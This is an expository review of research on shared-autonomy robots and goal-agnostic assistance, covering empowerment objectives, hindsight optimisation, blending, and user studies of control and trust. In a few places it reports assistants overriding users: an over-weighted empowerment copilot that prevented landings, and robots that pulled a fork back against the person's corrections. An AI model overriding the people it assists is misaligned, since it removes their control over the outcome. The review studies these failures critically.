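Assistance games normally assume that the person knows the reward. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that methods that treat people's choices as nearly optimal can fail when people are still learning what they want. They study a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The person's early choices are partly experiments, so the robot shouldn't treat them as settled preferences.

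An assistant can also help without inferring any goal, by trying to increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much their actions can affect what happens. This addresses the harm of ruling out goals the person hasn't chosen yet, which better goal recognition does not. Such an assistant has a reason not to purée the berries, since that would leave the cook fewer possible outcomes.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use a standard definition. Let A be a sequence of actions the person could take over the next T steps, and let S be the state of the world afterwards. Starting from the current state s, the person's empowerment is

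E(s) = max over p(A) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that also appears in Fern and Tadepalli's limit on refused offers. H(S) is the uncertainty about the final state when someone picks the actions at random with probabilities p(A). H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The difference is large when different actions reliably lead to different results. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all choices of p(A), so it describes what the person could do, whether or not they are likely to do it.

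If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Du and colleagues describe a robot that operates doors A to D for a person who wants to go through C. A robot that infers goals might guess B and open the wrong door. A robot that maximises empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

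Suppose the person can stay where they are or go through any open door. With every door shut, they can reach only one place, so their empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Opening door B raises it to 1 bit, opening C as well raises it to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and opening D adds nothing.

The assistant's reward is the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight, plus a reward for anything else that matters regardless of the goal, such as avoiding collisions. If the weight is too small, the assistant gains little reward for protecting the person's options, and if it is too large, the assistant may protect them even when this interferes with what the person is trying to do.

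### What happened when assistants ignored the goal

Du and colleagues first tested this in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. The person reached the goal within 1,000 steps in these shares of 100 trials:

| Assistant | Person trapped in the centre | Person trapped in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 100% |
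| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 92% |
| Infers the goal with every square as a candidate | 50% | 90% |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 100% |

The goal-inferring assistants failed when they moved a block onto the goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so the block stayed there. An assistant that increased empowerment would have moved the block away to give the person more places to go.

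When goal inference had the right candidates, though, the person needed 2.6 steps from the centre, compared with 4.8 with the empowerment assistant. Some of the failures also seem avoidable, because a person who walks up to a block and stops there gives a strong hint about what is under it, which a better goal recogniser might have used.

Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a difficult game where the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the flags. Calculating empowerment took too long, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute. The copilot simulated ten random action sequences from the current position and measured how widely the results varied. Each person played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one that lacked the empowerment reward, without knowing the difference.

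Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other one. They also agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They gave it a higher average score for leaving them enough control, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Several comments suggest that the copilot helped by slowing and steadying the craft, which nobody had programmed it to do, although players lost some control over sideways movement.

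When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering. A craft has far fewer places it can go once it lands, so the copilot kept the player's options open by preventing the landing. An assistant that only maximizes options could similarly hide a cook's blender, because blended ingredients can't be separated again.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a slightly different measure, effective empowerment, which is how much the person's actions affect the future given how they and the assistant actually behave, rather than the most control the person could have. Keeping the blender free would add little to this measure for a person who never makes smoothies.

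The assistant learns two predictors of future states, only one of which takes into account the person's current action. It earns a higher reward when knowing the action makes the eventual outcome much easier to predict. It also looks ahead, so it can reduce the person's influence now if that will increase it later.

The paper proves a connection between this measure and what people want. If the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable, and the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

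average reward ≥ (e/β) · √(effective empowerment)

Here e is about 2.718, and β describes how consistently the person picks better actions. Quadrupling effective empowerment doubles the guaranteed minimum reward, but the actual reward doesn't have to rise, because it may already be well above that minimum. People's goals also aren't spread evenly over all possible outcomes, since hardly anyone wants the flour on the floor.

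With two blocks in the grid, the new method and Du and colleagues' method ended up about equally good. With more blocks, the new method did much better, and the older one did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The paper also tested both in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate people. Higher scores are better:

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
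|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens, but this isn't strong evidence against inferring goals, because the reward-inferring assistant was a weak baseline. It was about as good as random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third. A comparison with a well-trained goal recogniser, like the one in AssistanceZero, would be a fairer test.

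In the ring-shaped kitchen, the empowerment assistant learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in an empty pot, and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. This left the choice of pot to the cook, but filling the second pot might have produced a soup sooner.

Every person in these tests, real or simulated, had a goal from the start. Empowerment should help an undecided person, because it doesn't depend on them having a goal, but none of the experiments tested that directly.

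### Which options, and whose?

The slower escapes from the grid and the hovering lander both reflect a weakness of help that isn't aimed at any goal, which is that it gives the person more possibilities but not necessarily the one they need next. Du and colleagues agree that goal inference is better when it is accurate, and suggest combining the two methods. An assistant might help towards the goal when it is sure what the goal is, and protect the person's options when it isn't sure or when the person seems stuck. They leave the details to future work.

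*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a language model that helps people write code. The assistant learns to write only the predictable part of what comes next. It takes the longest continuation whose combined probability, as estimated by another language model, stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4. The first three have a combined probability of 0.73, but the fourth would reduce it to 0.29, so the assistant stops after the third.

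The person then makes the next design decision without first typing the routine code. The method doesn't use an explicit list of goals, but the result is close to working on what the likely goals share, since code is predictable when most of the programs the person might be writing include it.

A measure that ignores goals may also protect options that nobody wants. It can count ten ways of spilling the milk as ten possibilities and baking a pie as only one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) examines the formal limits of such measures, including measures whose values stay the same when the goals are reassigned among the outcomes. These can't distinguish losing the pie from losing one way to spill the milk.

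Effective empowerment partly avoids this by giving weight to what people actually do. That creates a different problem for someone who is undecided or wants to try something new, because their past behaviour may not include the option they will want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead measures power as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The assistant doesn't have to guess the person's current goal, but somebody still has to decide which goals to include.

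People also close off options on purpose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that discouraged them from having a child, to preserve their travel options, would be working against what they want. Baking a pie also closes off options, on a smaller scale, because it uses up the berries. An assistance game handles this more naturally, because the robot keeps the other fillings possible only while it is unsure which one Alice wants.

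The remaining objection is that an assistant that increases one person's empowerment can reduce a bystander's, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows. In a shared kitchen, for example, a robot that keeps every burner free for one cook leaves none for the other. The problem went mostly unnoticed because earlier work studied one assistant with one person, or treated everyone else as an opponent. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also notes that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an assistant that takes away a chosen person's options.

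*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines the power of everyone affected into a single objective, using principles from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's interests into one decision. The designer then has to decide how to weigh one cook's extra burner against the other cook's lost one.

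## How people responded to robots that help towards several goals at once

Javdani and colleagues ran three experiments in which people worked with both a robot that used hindsight optimisation to help towards every likely goal at once and a predict-then-act robot. In two experiments they steered a robot arm with joysticks, and in the other they wrapped gifts beside a robot that had its own job. People steering the arm finished sooner with hindsight optimisation, but they didn't always prefer it.

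### Two ways to share a joystick

In the joystick experiments, the predict-then-act robot used blending, a method that Dragan and Srinivasa had published in 2013. The robot works out what it would do for one goal and mixes that with the person's command:

movement = α · robot's command + (1 − α) · person's command

When α is 0 the person has full control, and when it is 1 the robot does. The value of α depends on the robot's confidence, which Javdani and colleagues calculated as

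confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest position for picking something up, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 20 centimetres and α equals the confidence, the robot does nothing at 30 centimetres and supplies three quarters of the command at 5 centimetres.

This formula uses only distance, so the robot would wait until the hand was close even if the person's steering had made the goal obvious early on. The experiments therefore compare several-goal help with only one kind of predict-then-act. A robot that based its confidence on probabilities might have started helping sooner.

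Blending can also turn two sensible commands into a bad one. If the person steers left around a glass and the robot steers right, the blended command may send the robot straight into it.

The several-goal robot receives the person's command and then adds its own. When the hand is far from every object, the robot pulls it towards each one in proportion to the probability that the object is the goal. Suppose two cups are 30 degrees to either side of straight ahead. If both are equally likely, the sideways pulls cancel, and the robot pushes the hand forward at 87% of the strength it would use for a single known cup. If one cup has a probability of 0.8, the forward push stays the same and the robot adds a sideways push towards that cup at 30% of the single-cup strength. The robot recalculates its command 50 times a second, and it pushes less near a likely object so that the person can make the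 final adjustments.

### Why the robot has to ignore its own movements

Many goal recognisers simplify by using only the hand's starting and current positions. This works if the person did all the moving, but when a robot helps, the hand's position partly reflects the robot's earlier estimate of the goal.

Suppose the robot gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.6 and drifts towards it. If it treats each small movement to the right as twice as likely when the person wants that cup, the probability rises to 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92, although the person hasn't touched the joystick. PRETCIL, the planner that spelled words with blocks, had the same weakness of counting its own movements as evidence of the person's goal.

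Javdani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying together only the probabilities of the person's inputs:

P(inputs | g) = P(u₁ | x₁, g) · P(u₂ | x₂, g) · …

Here uₜ and xₜ are the person's joystick input and the hand's position at time t. If the person lets go of the joystick while the hand is far from everything, the robot may keep moving but its belief stays the same.

The protection is weaker near an object, because the method treats leaving the hand there as a sign that the person probably wants that object, even if the robot did most of the moving. The method also assumes that people steer as though the robot weren't helping, but some participants clearly didn't.

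### Ten people picking up a cup

In the grasping experiment, ten people with robotics experience used each method to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the several-goal method (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. The several-goal method tended to save more time on grasps that took longer with blending.

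Participants recognised that the several-goal method was quick, but they felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007). Their average preference also leaned towards blending, at 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the several-goal method), but this wasn't significantly different from the neutral score of 4. One participant got faster with practice but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

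The joystick recordings suggest why people preferred different methods. Some people who preferred the several-goal method let the robot do most of the moving and steered only enough to show which object they wanted. One of them never used the joystick along one axis, because the robot was already moving in that direction for all three objects.

People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. Javdani and colleagues checked what the robot would have done for one of these people if it had known the goal, and found that the person's input sometimes opposed those actions too. The disagreement was at least partly about how to reach the object, so better goal recognition wouldn't have removed it. Even this person was faster with the method that helps towards several goals at once.

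Another participant disliked the method at first but came to prefer it slightly. The experiment recorded only three grasps per method, too few to show whether others would have changed their minds in the same way.

### Getting a bite onto a fork

Eating is one of the most important uses for an assistive arm, but people who own one rarely eat with it because controlling it takes too much effort. In the feeding experiment, 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The robot then speared the bite and served it.

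The fork could move in three directions and rotate in three, but the joystick had only two axes, so people had to press a button to switch between three control modes. They made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control with no help, blending, help towards several goals at once, and full autonomy, in which the robot picked a bite itself. Javdani and colleagues excluded one person who hadn't understood the instructions, and another missed the blending trials because part of the robot broke.

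With several-goal help, people had the fork in position after 18.5 seconds on average. Blending took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping, so it usually hadn't started by then, and it helped only 31% of the time. People also succeeded more often with several-goal help than with blending, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0498). Eight of the 22 people never switched modes. Blending reduced joystick movement compared with direct control, but it didn't significantly improve success, time or the number of mode switches.

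This time, people ranked the several-goal method above blending (p = 0.006) and liked it more (p = 0.012), although they again felt less in control. They didn't rank it significantly above direct control. The result is good evidence that people prefer early help to late help, but not that they prefer it to no help.

Full autonomy was the fastest method, but it ignored which bite the person wanted. One participant complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". People tended to prefer direct control, even though it was slower and took more effort. The autonomous trials are the clearest case in the three experiments of a robot helping towards a goal the person hadn't chosen. But they also took away all of the person's control, so we can't tell how much of the dislike came from getting the wrong bite. We also can't use the success rate to tell how often that happened, because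 people named their bite aloud before every attempt except the autonomous ones.

The several-goal method could also cause trouble when the robot had identified the right bite. The camera's estimate of the bite's position was sometimes slightly off, and when the person moved the fork to correct this, the robot kept moving it back. The method accounted for uncertainty about which bite the person wanted, but not about where that bite was. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect when the person is struggling against it and help less.

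What people blamed for failures also varied with the type of control. Eight people had a failed attempt under full autonomy, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Nineteen failed at least once under direct control, but only two commented on their own performance, while others blamed things like the joystick or their view of the plate. With blending and several-goal help, people didn't blame the robot for misaligned forks. Sharing control may make people more forgiving, but this evidence comes from written comments rather than a measure of trust.

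### Why people liked early help more in one task

In the grasping task, the hand didn't have to rotate until it was near the object. By then blending had usually started to help, so the person did the easy steering and the robot handled the fiddly rotation.

The feeding task began with turning the fork to point downwards, which was fiddly because it required switching modes repeatedly. Blending didn't help at this stage, and one participant said of it that "most of the hard work was done by me". People said the most useful help from the several-goal method was the early help with turning the fork. All three bites required the same rotation, so the robot could start on it without knowing which bite the person wanted.

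Javdani and colleagues think people were more willing to give up control when this spared them the tedious mode switches. This is plausible, but they arrived at the explanation after seeing the results, and the experiments differed in other ways. The grasping participants had robotics experience and could move the hand in all three directions without switching modes. The feeding participants came from the local community and used a more awkward joystick. A better test would give the same people two versions of one task, with the awkward part at the start in one and at the end in the other.

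If the explanation is right, the total amount of help matters less than whether it comes during the parts people find hard. A designer could then limit early help to those parts and leave the rest to the person.

### Wrapping gifts beside a robot

In the third experiment, 28 people each sat across a table from HERB, a two-armed robot, with four boxes between them. The person tied a ribbon around each box and the robot stamped each one, in any order. They couldn't easily work on the same box at once, so the robot had to predict which box the person would choose and go to a different one. Moving towards a box the person probably didn't want yet was useful for several of the person's likely goals.

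The several-goal robot kept updating its belief about the person's goal and could change direction at any time. The predict-then-act robot waited until one box had a 50% probability of being the person's goal, then chose a different box to stamp and stopped watching the person until it had finished. A third robot stamped the boxes in a random order and ignored the person.

Javdani and colleagues counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's. The several-goal robot was never in collision, while the predict-then-act robot was in collision 0.44% of the time, or about a quarter of a second per session. The difference was statistically significant. However, the predict-then-act robot both committed to one prediction and stopped watching the person. A robot that committed but kept watching might also have avoided the collisions.

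The whole job took longest with the several-goal robot, averaging 65.9 seconds, compared with 60.6 for predict-then-act and 58.6 for the robot that ignored the person. The 2017 manuscript reports the 5.3-second difference from predict-then-act as significant (p = 0.032). *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, by Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, reported the same experiment a year earlier and found no significant difference. The two reports corrected for multiple comparisons in slightly different ways, so the result is borderline.

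People took about the same time to tie their ribbons whichever robot they worked with, and they usually finished before the robot. The several-goal robot moved more slowly partly because it kept replanning, while the other two used a more optimised motion planner. A faster version might remove the delay, so considering several goals may not in itself slow the task.

Participants rated each robot on eight questions about safety and collaboration, with scores from 1 to 7. The average ratings depended on whether they had experienced a collision:

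| Robot | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the person | 5.6 (14 people) | 4.4 (12 people) |
| Predict-then-act | 5.4 (18 people) | 4.9 (8 people) |
| Several-goal | 5.3 (26 people) | – |

Collisions significantly affected people's ratings of the robots (p = 0.018), but the robots' method did not (p = 0.733). Across all participants, the three robots' average ratings were 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, so avoiding collisions gave the several-goal robot only a tiny advantage. People seem to have judged the robots by whether they got in the way, without rating one higher just for considering several goals.

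One of the eight questions was whether people trusted HERB, but Pellegrinelli and colleagues combined all the answers into one score. The experiment therefore can't show whether early commitment reduced trust. They also didn't assign collisions at random, so people who reached more quickly or worked closer to the robot may have had more collisions and also rated it differently.

### Faster, but less in control

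People in both joystick experiments felt less in control when the robot gave more help. This also happens when there is only one goal to help with, so it is not specific to helping towards several goals. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people steered a robot arm towards a single object that was specified to the robot in advance. More help improved performance but reduced people's sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions control what happens.

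Collier and colleagues propose measuring part of this effect by the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the robot moves. Suppose the person pushes forward and the robot's own command is directly right. If the robot supplies a quarter of the combined command, the hand moves 18 degrees away from the person's direction, and if it supplies half, 45 degrees. A robot could calculate this angle during the task. A large angle that persisted near a bite of food might mean that the robot was pulling the fork back to the wrong place.

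Helping towards several goals at once may also be a problem because the robot's movements can be hard to predict. A person who wants the left-hand cup might expect the robot to go left or stay still, but it may go straight ahead because that helps with both cups. One person in the grasping experiment said the robot "did things that I was not expecting". An explanation beforehand might have helped, but Javdani and colleagues deliberately didn't tell people how the methods worked.

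*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) gives some support to the idea that understanding the robot matters. Participants rated how much in control they would feel with different household robots. They felt less in control if the robot acted by itself or if a third party had programmed or operated it. But a robot they had programmed themselves largely preserved their sense of control, even though it acted autonomously. For risky jobs, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, participants had a significantly stronger preference for robots that prioritized their control.

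People also differ in how much control they will give up for speed. *SAPS* (2026) cites a study by Gopinath and colleagues in which some of the 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, preferred keeping control to getting the best performance. Collier and colleagues describe another study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full autonomy took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. So people probably don't always come to prefer more help once they are used to it.

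The participants in the feeding experiment were able-bodied. Someone who eats with a robot arm every day might value the saved effort more, or might have practised enough to need less help. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021) cite a survey in which people with physical disabilities preferred partial autonomy for eating. They also tested their system with two disabled adults, who used it to cut tofu and assemble a dessert faster and more accurately than with standard controls. Their robot weights its help by the probability of each goal, but this test compared ways of translating joystick movements, so it doesn't show whether helping towards several goals was better than choosing one.

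The experiments by Javdani and colleagues were also small and simple. None had more than four goals, and the goals were close together, which makes it easy to find movements that help towards several of them. Participants also knew what they wanted in almost every trial, so the experiments provide little evidence about helping people who haven't decided.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

*HARMONIC* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2018) is the closest thing to a repeat. It is a dataset from 24 new participants who did a similar feeding task with three marshmallows. The robot used the same several-goal algorithm, but its share of the command varied between 0, 33%, 67% and 100%. Even at 100%, it used the person's joystick movements to infer which marshmallow they wanted. Varying the share would be a good way to separate the effect of losing control from the effect of getting the wrong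 marshmallow, but the study didn't include a predict-then-act robot, and the paper describes the recordings without comparing people's performance or preferences.

More recent systems often combine the two approaches. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a robot that first averages its commands for all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. It then blends this average with the person's command, giving the average more weight when it is more confident about the goal. Low confidence can therefore limit the robot's help even when the likely goals all call for the same movement. If three bites are equally likely and all lie straight ahead, the averaged command is to move forward, but it gets little weight because the robot has low confidence in any single bite.

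Averaging can also produce a movement that doesn't help the person. *Assistron* (2026) tested a robot that uses a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a task that involved putting a grape in a drawer, simple blending could become ineffective when the model's possible movements differed from one another and conflicted with the person's command. A method that took account of the full range of possible movements gave more consistent help.

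*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) tested BRACE, a system that decides how strongly to help based on the probabilities it assigns to all the possible goals. Twelve people moved a cursor past obstacles to a target. BRACE supplied 28% of the command on average at the start, when the target was unclear, and 74% later. People reached the target in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, compared with 92.5% with the best competing method and 72.1% without help, and they rated BRACE highly.

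Farhadi and colleagues prove that the best level of help falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. This seems to contradict the advice to help early, but the proof doesn't rule out strong early help when one movement helps equally with every goal. The proof assumes that additional help benefits the true goal more than it benefits the candidate goals on average, and that assumption fails in this case.

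The experiment doesn't show how BRACE would compare with a version of itself that committed to the most likely goal, because the methods it was tested against worked quite differently. One intervened only when it estimated that its own action was better than the person's, and another learned to help without explicitly estimating how likely each goal was. BRACE also showed people which target it had inferred they wanted and how much it was helping. This may account for some of the high ratings, since the several-goal robot in the earlier experiments didn't show people this information.

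In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, participants showed the strongest recent preference against a robot committing to one goal. Twelve people used a robot arm for tabletop tasks, with direct control and with three kinds of help. One of these, CASPER, predicts a single goal and then carries out the whole action itself. It often chose the wrong goal, so people had to keep overriding it, and they complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The paper's own system helped only when one goal had a probability above 0.8, and even then it supplied only a tenth of the command.

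Eleven of the twelve people preferred this system, and the other preferred direct control. They weren't noticeably faster with it than with direct control, but they spent less time steering. The new system also predicted goals more accurately than CASPER, so people may have liked it for its better guesses, its gentle assistance or both. Because the system still helps with only the most likely goal, their preference isn't evidence for helping towards several goals at once.

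## What wrong or unrequested help does to trust and cooperation

Like Freedman, Fung and colleagues, other researchers warn that a robot loses people's trust by helping with something they didn't choose. According to *Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019), a person who insists on one path and finds that the robot won't follow may trust it less and stop using it. *Towards Proactive Robot Behaviour in Assistive Tasks* makes a similar point about robots that step in when nobody needs them. Both papers give the claim as a reason for a design, and their experiments weren't meant to test it.

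Each of the relevant experiments tests only part of the claim. In two of them, robots pulled people towards the wrong goal, but the experimenters measured speed, preferences and steering instead of trust. Three others asked people about trust but varied something slightly different, such as whether the robot had to be told the goal.

### Why wrong help might reduce trust

Wrong help can bother people for several reasons, and a designer would deal with each of them differently.

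| Possible cause | Example in the kitchen | How an experimenter could isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | The robot puts the blender where the person wants to roll out pastry | Have the robot do the same wrong work out of the way |
| Wasted effort | The person has to put the yoghurt back in the refrigerator | Have the robot clear up after itself |
| Loss of control | The robot starts a step before the person can object | Let the person approve or refuse each action |
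| Evidence of unreliability | After two wrong guesses, the person expects a third | Compare with a robot that makes other mistakes, such as dropping a spoon |
| Feeling misread or judged incompetent | The robot takes over the pastry after the person tears it | Give the same help with different explanations |

In the gift-wrapping experiment, people rated the robots lower after a collision, which is some evidence about the effect of obstruction. Most other experiments change several factors at once.

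Losing trust isn't always bad. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe trust as a willingness to rely on something under uncertainty and risk, and note that too much of it can cause accidents. If a robot guesses wrong half the time, people should trust its guesses less. The loss is more worrying if people also stop accepting help that the robot is good at giving, or if one wrong guess reduces trust more than it should.

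People may show that they are unwilling to cooperate with a robot by steering against it, ignoring it, stopping it, or refusing its next offer. But the same behaviour can have different causes. In a computer game described in Aronson and Short (2024), *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, twenty-four people moved a very fast spiked ball around a screen to pop bubbles. In one version, the software did all the steering and used their key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted. They popped the most bubbles this way, but ten of them described pressing keys more or less at random (one wrote of "mashing the arrow keys"), and eight described pressing hardly any. Someone who presses nothing may be relying on the software completely or may have given up on influencing it. Either way, the software gets little useful evidence about what they want.

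### Reaching for the wrong object

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, varied whether the robot was right about the person's goal. Eight students steered a robot arm with their body movements, which a camera tracked, and tried to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half of the trials, the experimenters told the robot which object was the goal. In the others, the robot assumed that the person wanted the nearer object until their movements brought them closer to the right one.

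The robot also gave two levels of help. With weak help, it assisted more as the arm approached the predicted object but never took over completely. With strong help, it took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Each student tried both levels with right and wrong predictions, and with objects that were easy or hard to reach.

Tasks took 28 seconds on average, and a wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds. Overall, tasks took 19.4 seconds longer with strong help than with weak help, because strong help did so badly when the prediction was wrong. When the prediction was right and the object was hard to reach, all eight students were faster with strong help.

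Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that strong help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. Given the 19.4-second difference, this implies that strong help saved roughly 9 seconds when the robot was right and added roughly 48 when it was wrong. By Horvitz's formula, a robot should be about 84% sure of the goal before it takes over. This threshold accounts only for time, so any loss of trust would raise it.

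People's preferences mostly followed the time they saved (the correlation was 0.66). But when the robot predicted the wrong goal and the object was hard to reach, some students strongly preferred weak help, even though strong help had delayed them less than it delayed others. Something other than the delay seems to have bothered them, though the experiment can't show whether it was losing control or being misread. When the robot predicted the right goal and the object was easy to reach, opinions split. Some students preferred weak help, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

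These results may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Dragan and Srinivasa describe one study in which people preferred full autonomy for a complicated movement problem, and another in which people preferred manual control for grasping objects. Autonomy saved a lot of time in the first study but not in the second.

When strong help headed for the wrong object, the students quickly steered against it. This lowered the robot's confidence, and it went back to following them. Opposing the robot was therefore a useful way to correct it, and doesn't show that people had stopped cooperating. However, people steered less precisely while getting strong help, which made their goals harder to recognise.

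Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing help towards the wrong goal, but it has no trust scale. The students rated the robot's helpfulness and its quality as a teammate, and both ratings closely followed their preferences. The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, because there were only eight students and the robot was wrong in half of the trials. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the right amount of help depends on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the person, and even who the person is.

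### Working around a robot that has the wrong goals

In Aronson and Short's second experiment, a robot arm always helped towards the wrong goal. Thirty people in a public walkway tried to use the arm to pick up one of two cups of sweets, and could keep the sweets if they succeeded. The robot used the several-goal algorithm from Javdani and colleagues, but its three candidate goals were empty spots around the cups. At first, the robot's command and the person's each counted for half of the movement.

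People picked up a cup in 35% of their first four attempts. Aronson and Short then adjusted the difficulty for the next four:

| Successes in the first four attempts | People | Person's share of the command afterwards | Robot's speed | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 80% | Halved | 95% |
| 2 | 9 | 50% | Unchanged | 44% |
| 3 or 4 | 5 | 20% | Raised by half | 50% |

Everyone succeeded at least once. People improved slightly with practice, averaging 0.3 more successes in the later attempts at each level than in the earlier ones. Some moved the arm around first to see how it responded. Others looked for positions above a cup where the robot's pull and their own steering balanced, so they barely had to touch the joystick on the way down.

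People can therefore learn to compensate for help towards the wrong place, at least in a simple task. The experiment doesn't show whether they would tolerate it for long, because they couldn't switch the help off, the session lasted about ten minutes, and they could win sweets. Participants didn't rate their trust in the robot. The experiment also had no condition without help, so we can't tell how much harm the wrong goals did. The high success rate in the first row came partly from the slower speed.

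Working around the robot also makes it harder for the robot to learn the person's goal. If someone pushes left to cancel a pull to the right, a recogniser that assumes people steer as they would without help will take the push as a sign that they want to go left. It can make the same mistake when someone moves the joystick just to see what happens.

### Acting on a guess instead of waiting to be told

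Zhang, Narayanan and colleagues (2015), in *A Human Factors Analysis of Proactive Support in Human-robot Teaming*, asked people directly about trust. In a simulated office building after a disaster, each of 16 volunteers steered a robot and worked with a second robot called Mary. The team had to find two casualties, take them to medical rooms and fetch medical kits. For half of the volunteers, Mary could infer their current goal using Ramírez and Geffner's method. For the other half, Mary could get the goal only from the volunteer.

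Suppose a volunteer found the badly injured casualty and set off for a medical room without telling Mary. The first version of Mary could see the robot pass on the corridor cameras, work out where it was going and fetch a kit, while the second would keep searching for casualties.

Teams with the version of Mary that inferred goals finished the whole task significantly faster. Volunteers liked her more (p < 0.001) and told her their goals much less often. They also rated her as more trustworthy, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072). Zhang and colleagues call the difference slight, but by their figures it is about one standard deviation. An experiment with eight people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or more, so trust may have risen substantially or not at all.

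Zhang and colleagues also counted how often people stopped Mary partway through a job and how often her goal conflicted with theirs. Both happened less often on average when she inferred goals, though again the differences weren't significant. Mary's guesses therefore didn't provoke obvious resistance.

Inferring goals did not significantly shorten the time it took to treat the badly injured casualty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may have kept the most important job for themselves because they weren't comfortable leaving it to Mary. This is a guess, and people may just have been good at treating the urgent case first.

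The experiment tests something close to the claim. It shows that people can welcome help based on a guess, but it doesn't separate Mary's right guesses from her wrong ones. A robot that is usually right could gain trust overall even if it loses some with each mistake.

### Who should decide when the robot helps

Help can also be unrequested when the robot knows the goal perfectly well. Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, had 18 people lay out food trays with PR2, a two-armed robot. The person and the robot both knew the final layout, and one item was always where only the robot could reach it. Everyone worked with three versions of the robot:

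- One waited for the person to say, "Robot, can you help me?"
- One stepped in when the person seemed to be stuck.
- One helped whenever it could do so without getting in the way.

Thirteen people liked the robot that helped whenever it could best, four preferred to ask for help, and one preferred the robot that waited for difficulties. Fourteen ranked the robot that waited as the worst, and some called it "lazy" or "hesitant". In a separate question, twelve said they would let the robot take the initiative and six said they would keep control.

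When people could ask the robot for help, they had it do about half of the actions. It also did about half when it helped whenever it could. People may have liked this automatic help because it was roughly what they would have asked for. They rated the two versions similarly, although asking made the job slower.

People also tried to work with the robot. One said she had moved more slowly than usual to give it time to help. Others started with items that only they could reach, so that the robot could do more of the rest. This is good evidence that unrequested help doesn't by itself make people less cooperative. But the robot always knew the goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about unchosen goals. The experiment also didn't include a trust scale.

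*Impact of Robot Initiative on Human-Robot Collaboration* reports a similar preference for working with a robot that gradually learned when to help over one that needed an instruction for every action. The first robot's behaviour was closer to what people expected, but they were also more afraid of it. A designer who looked only at preferences would miss that people can be uneasy about a robot they like working with.

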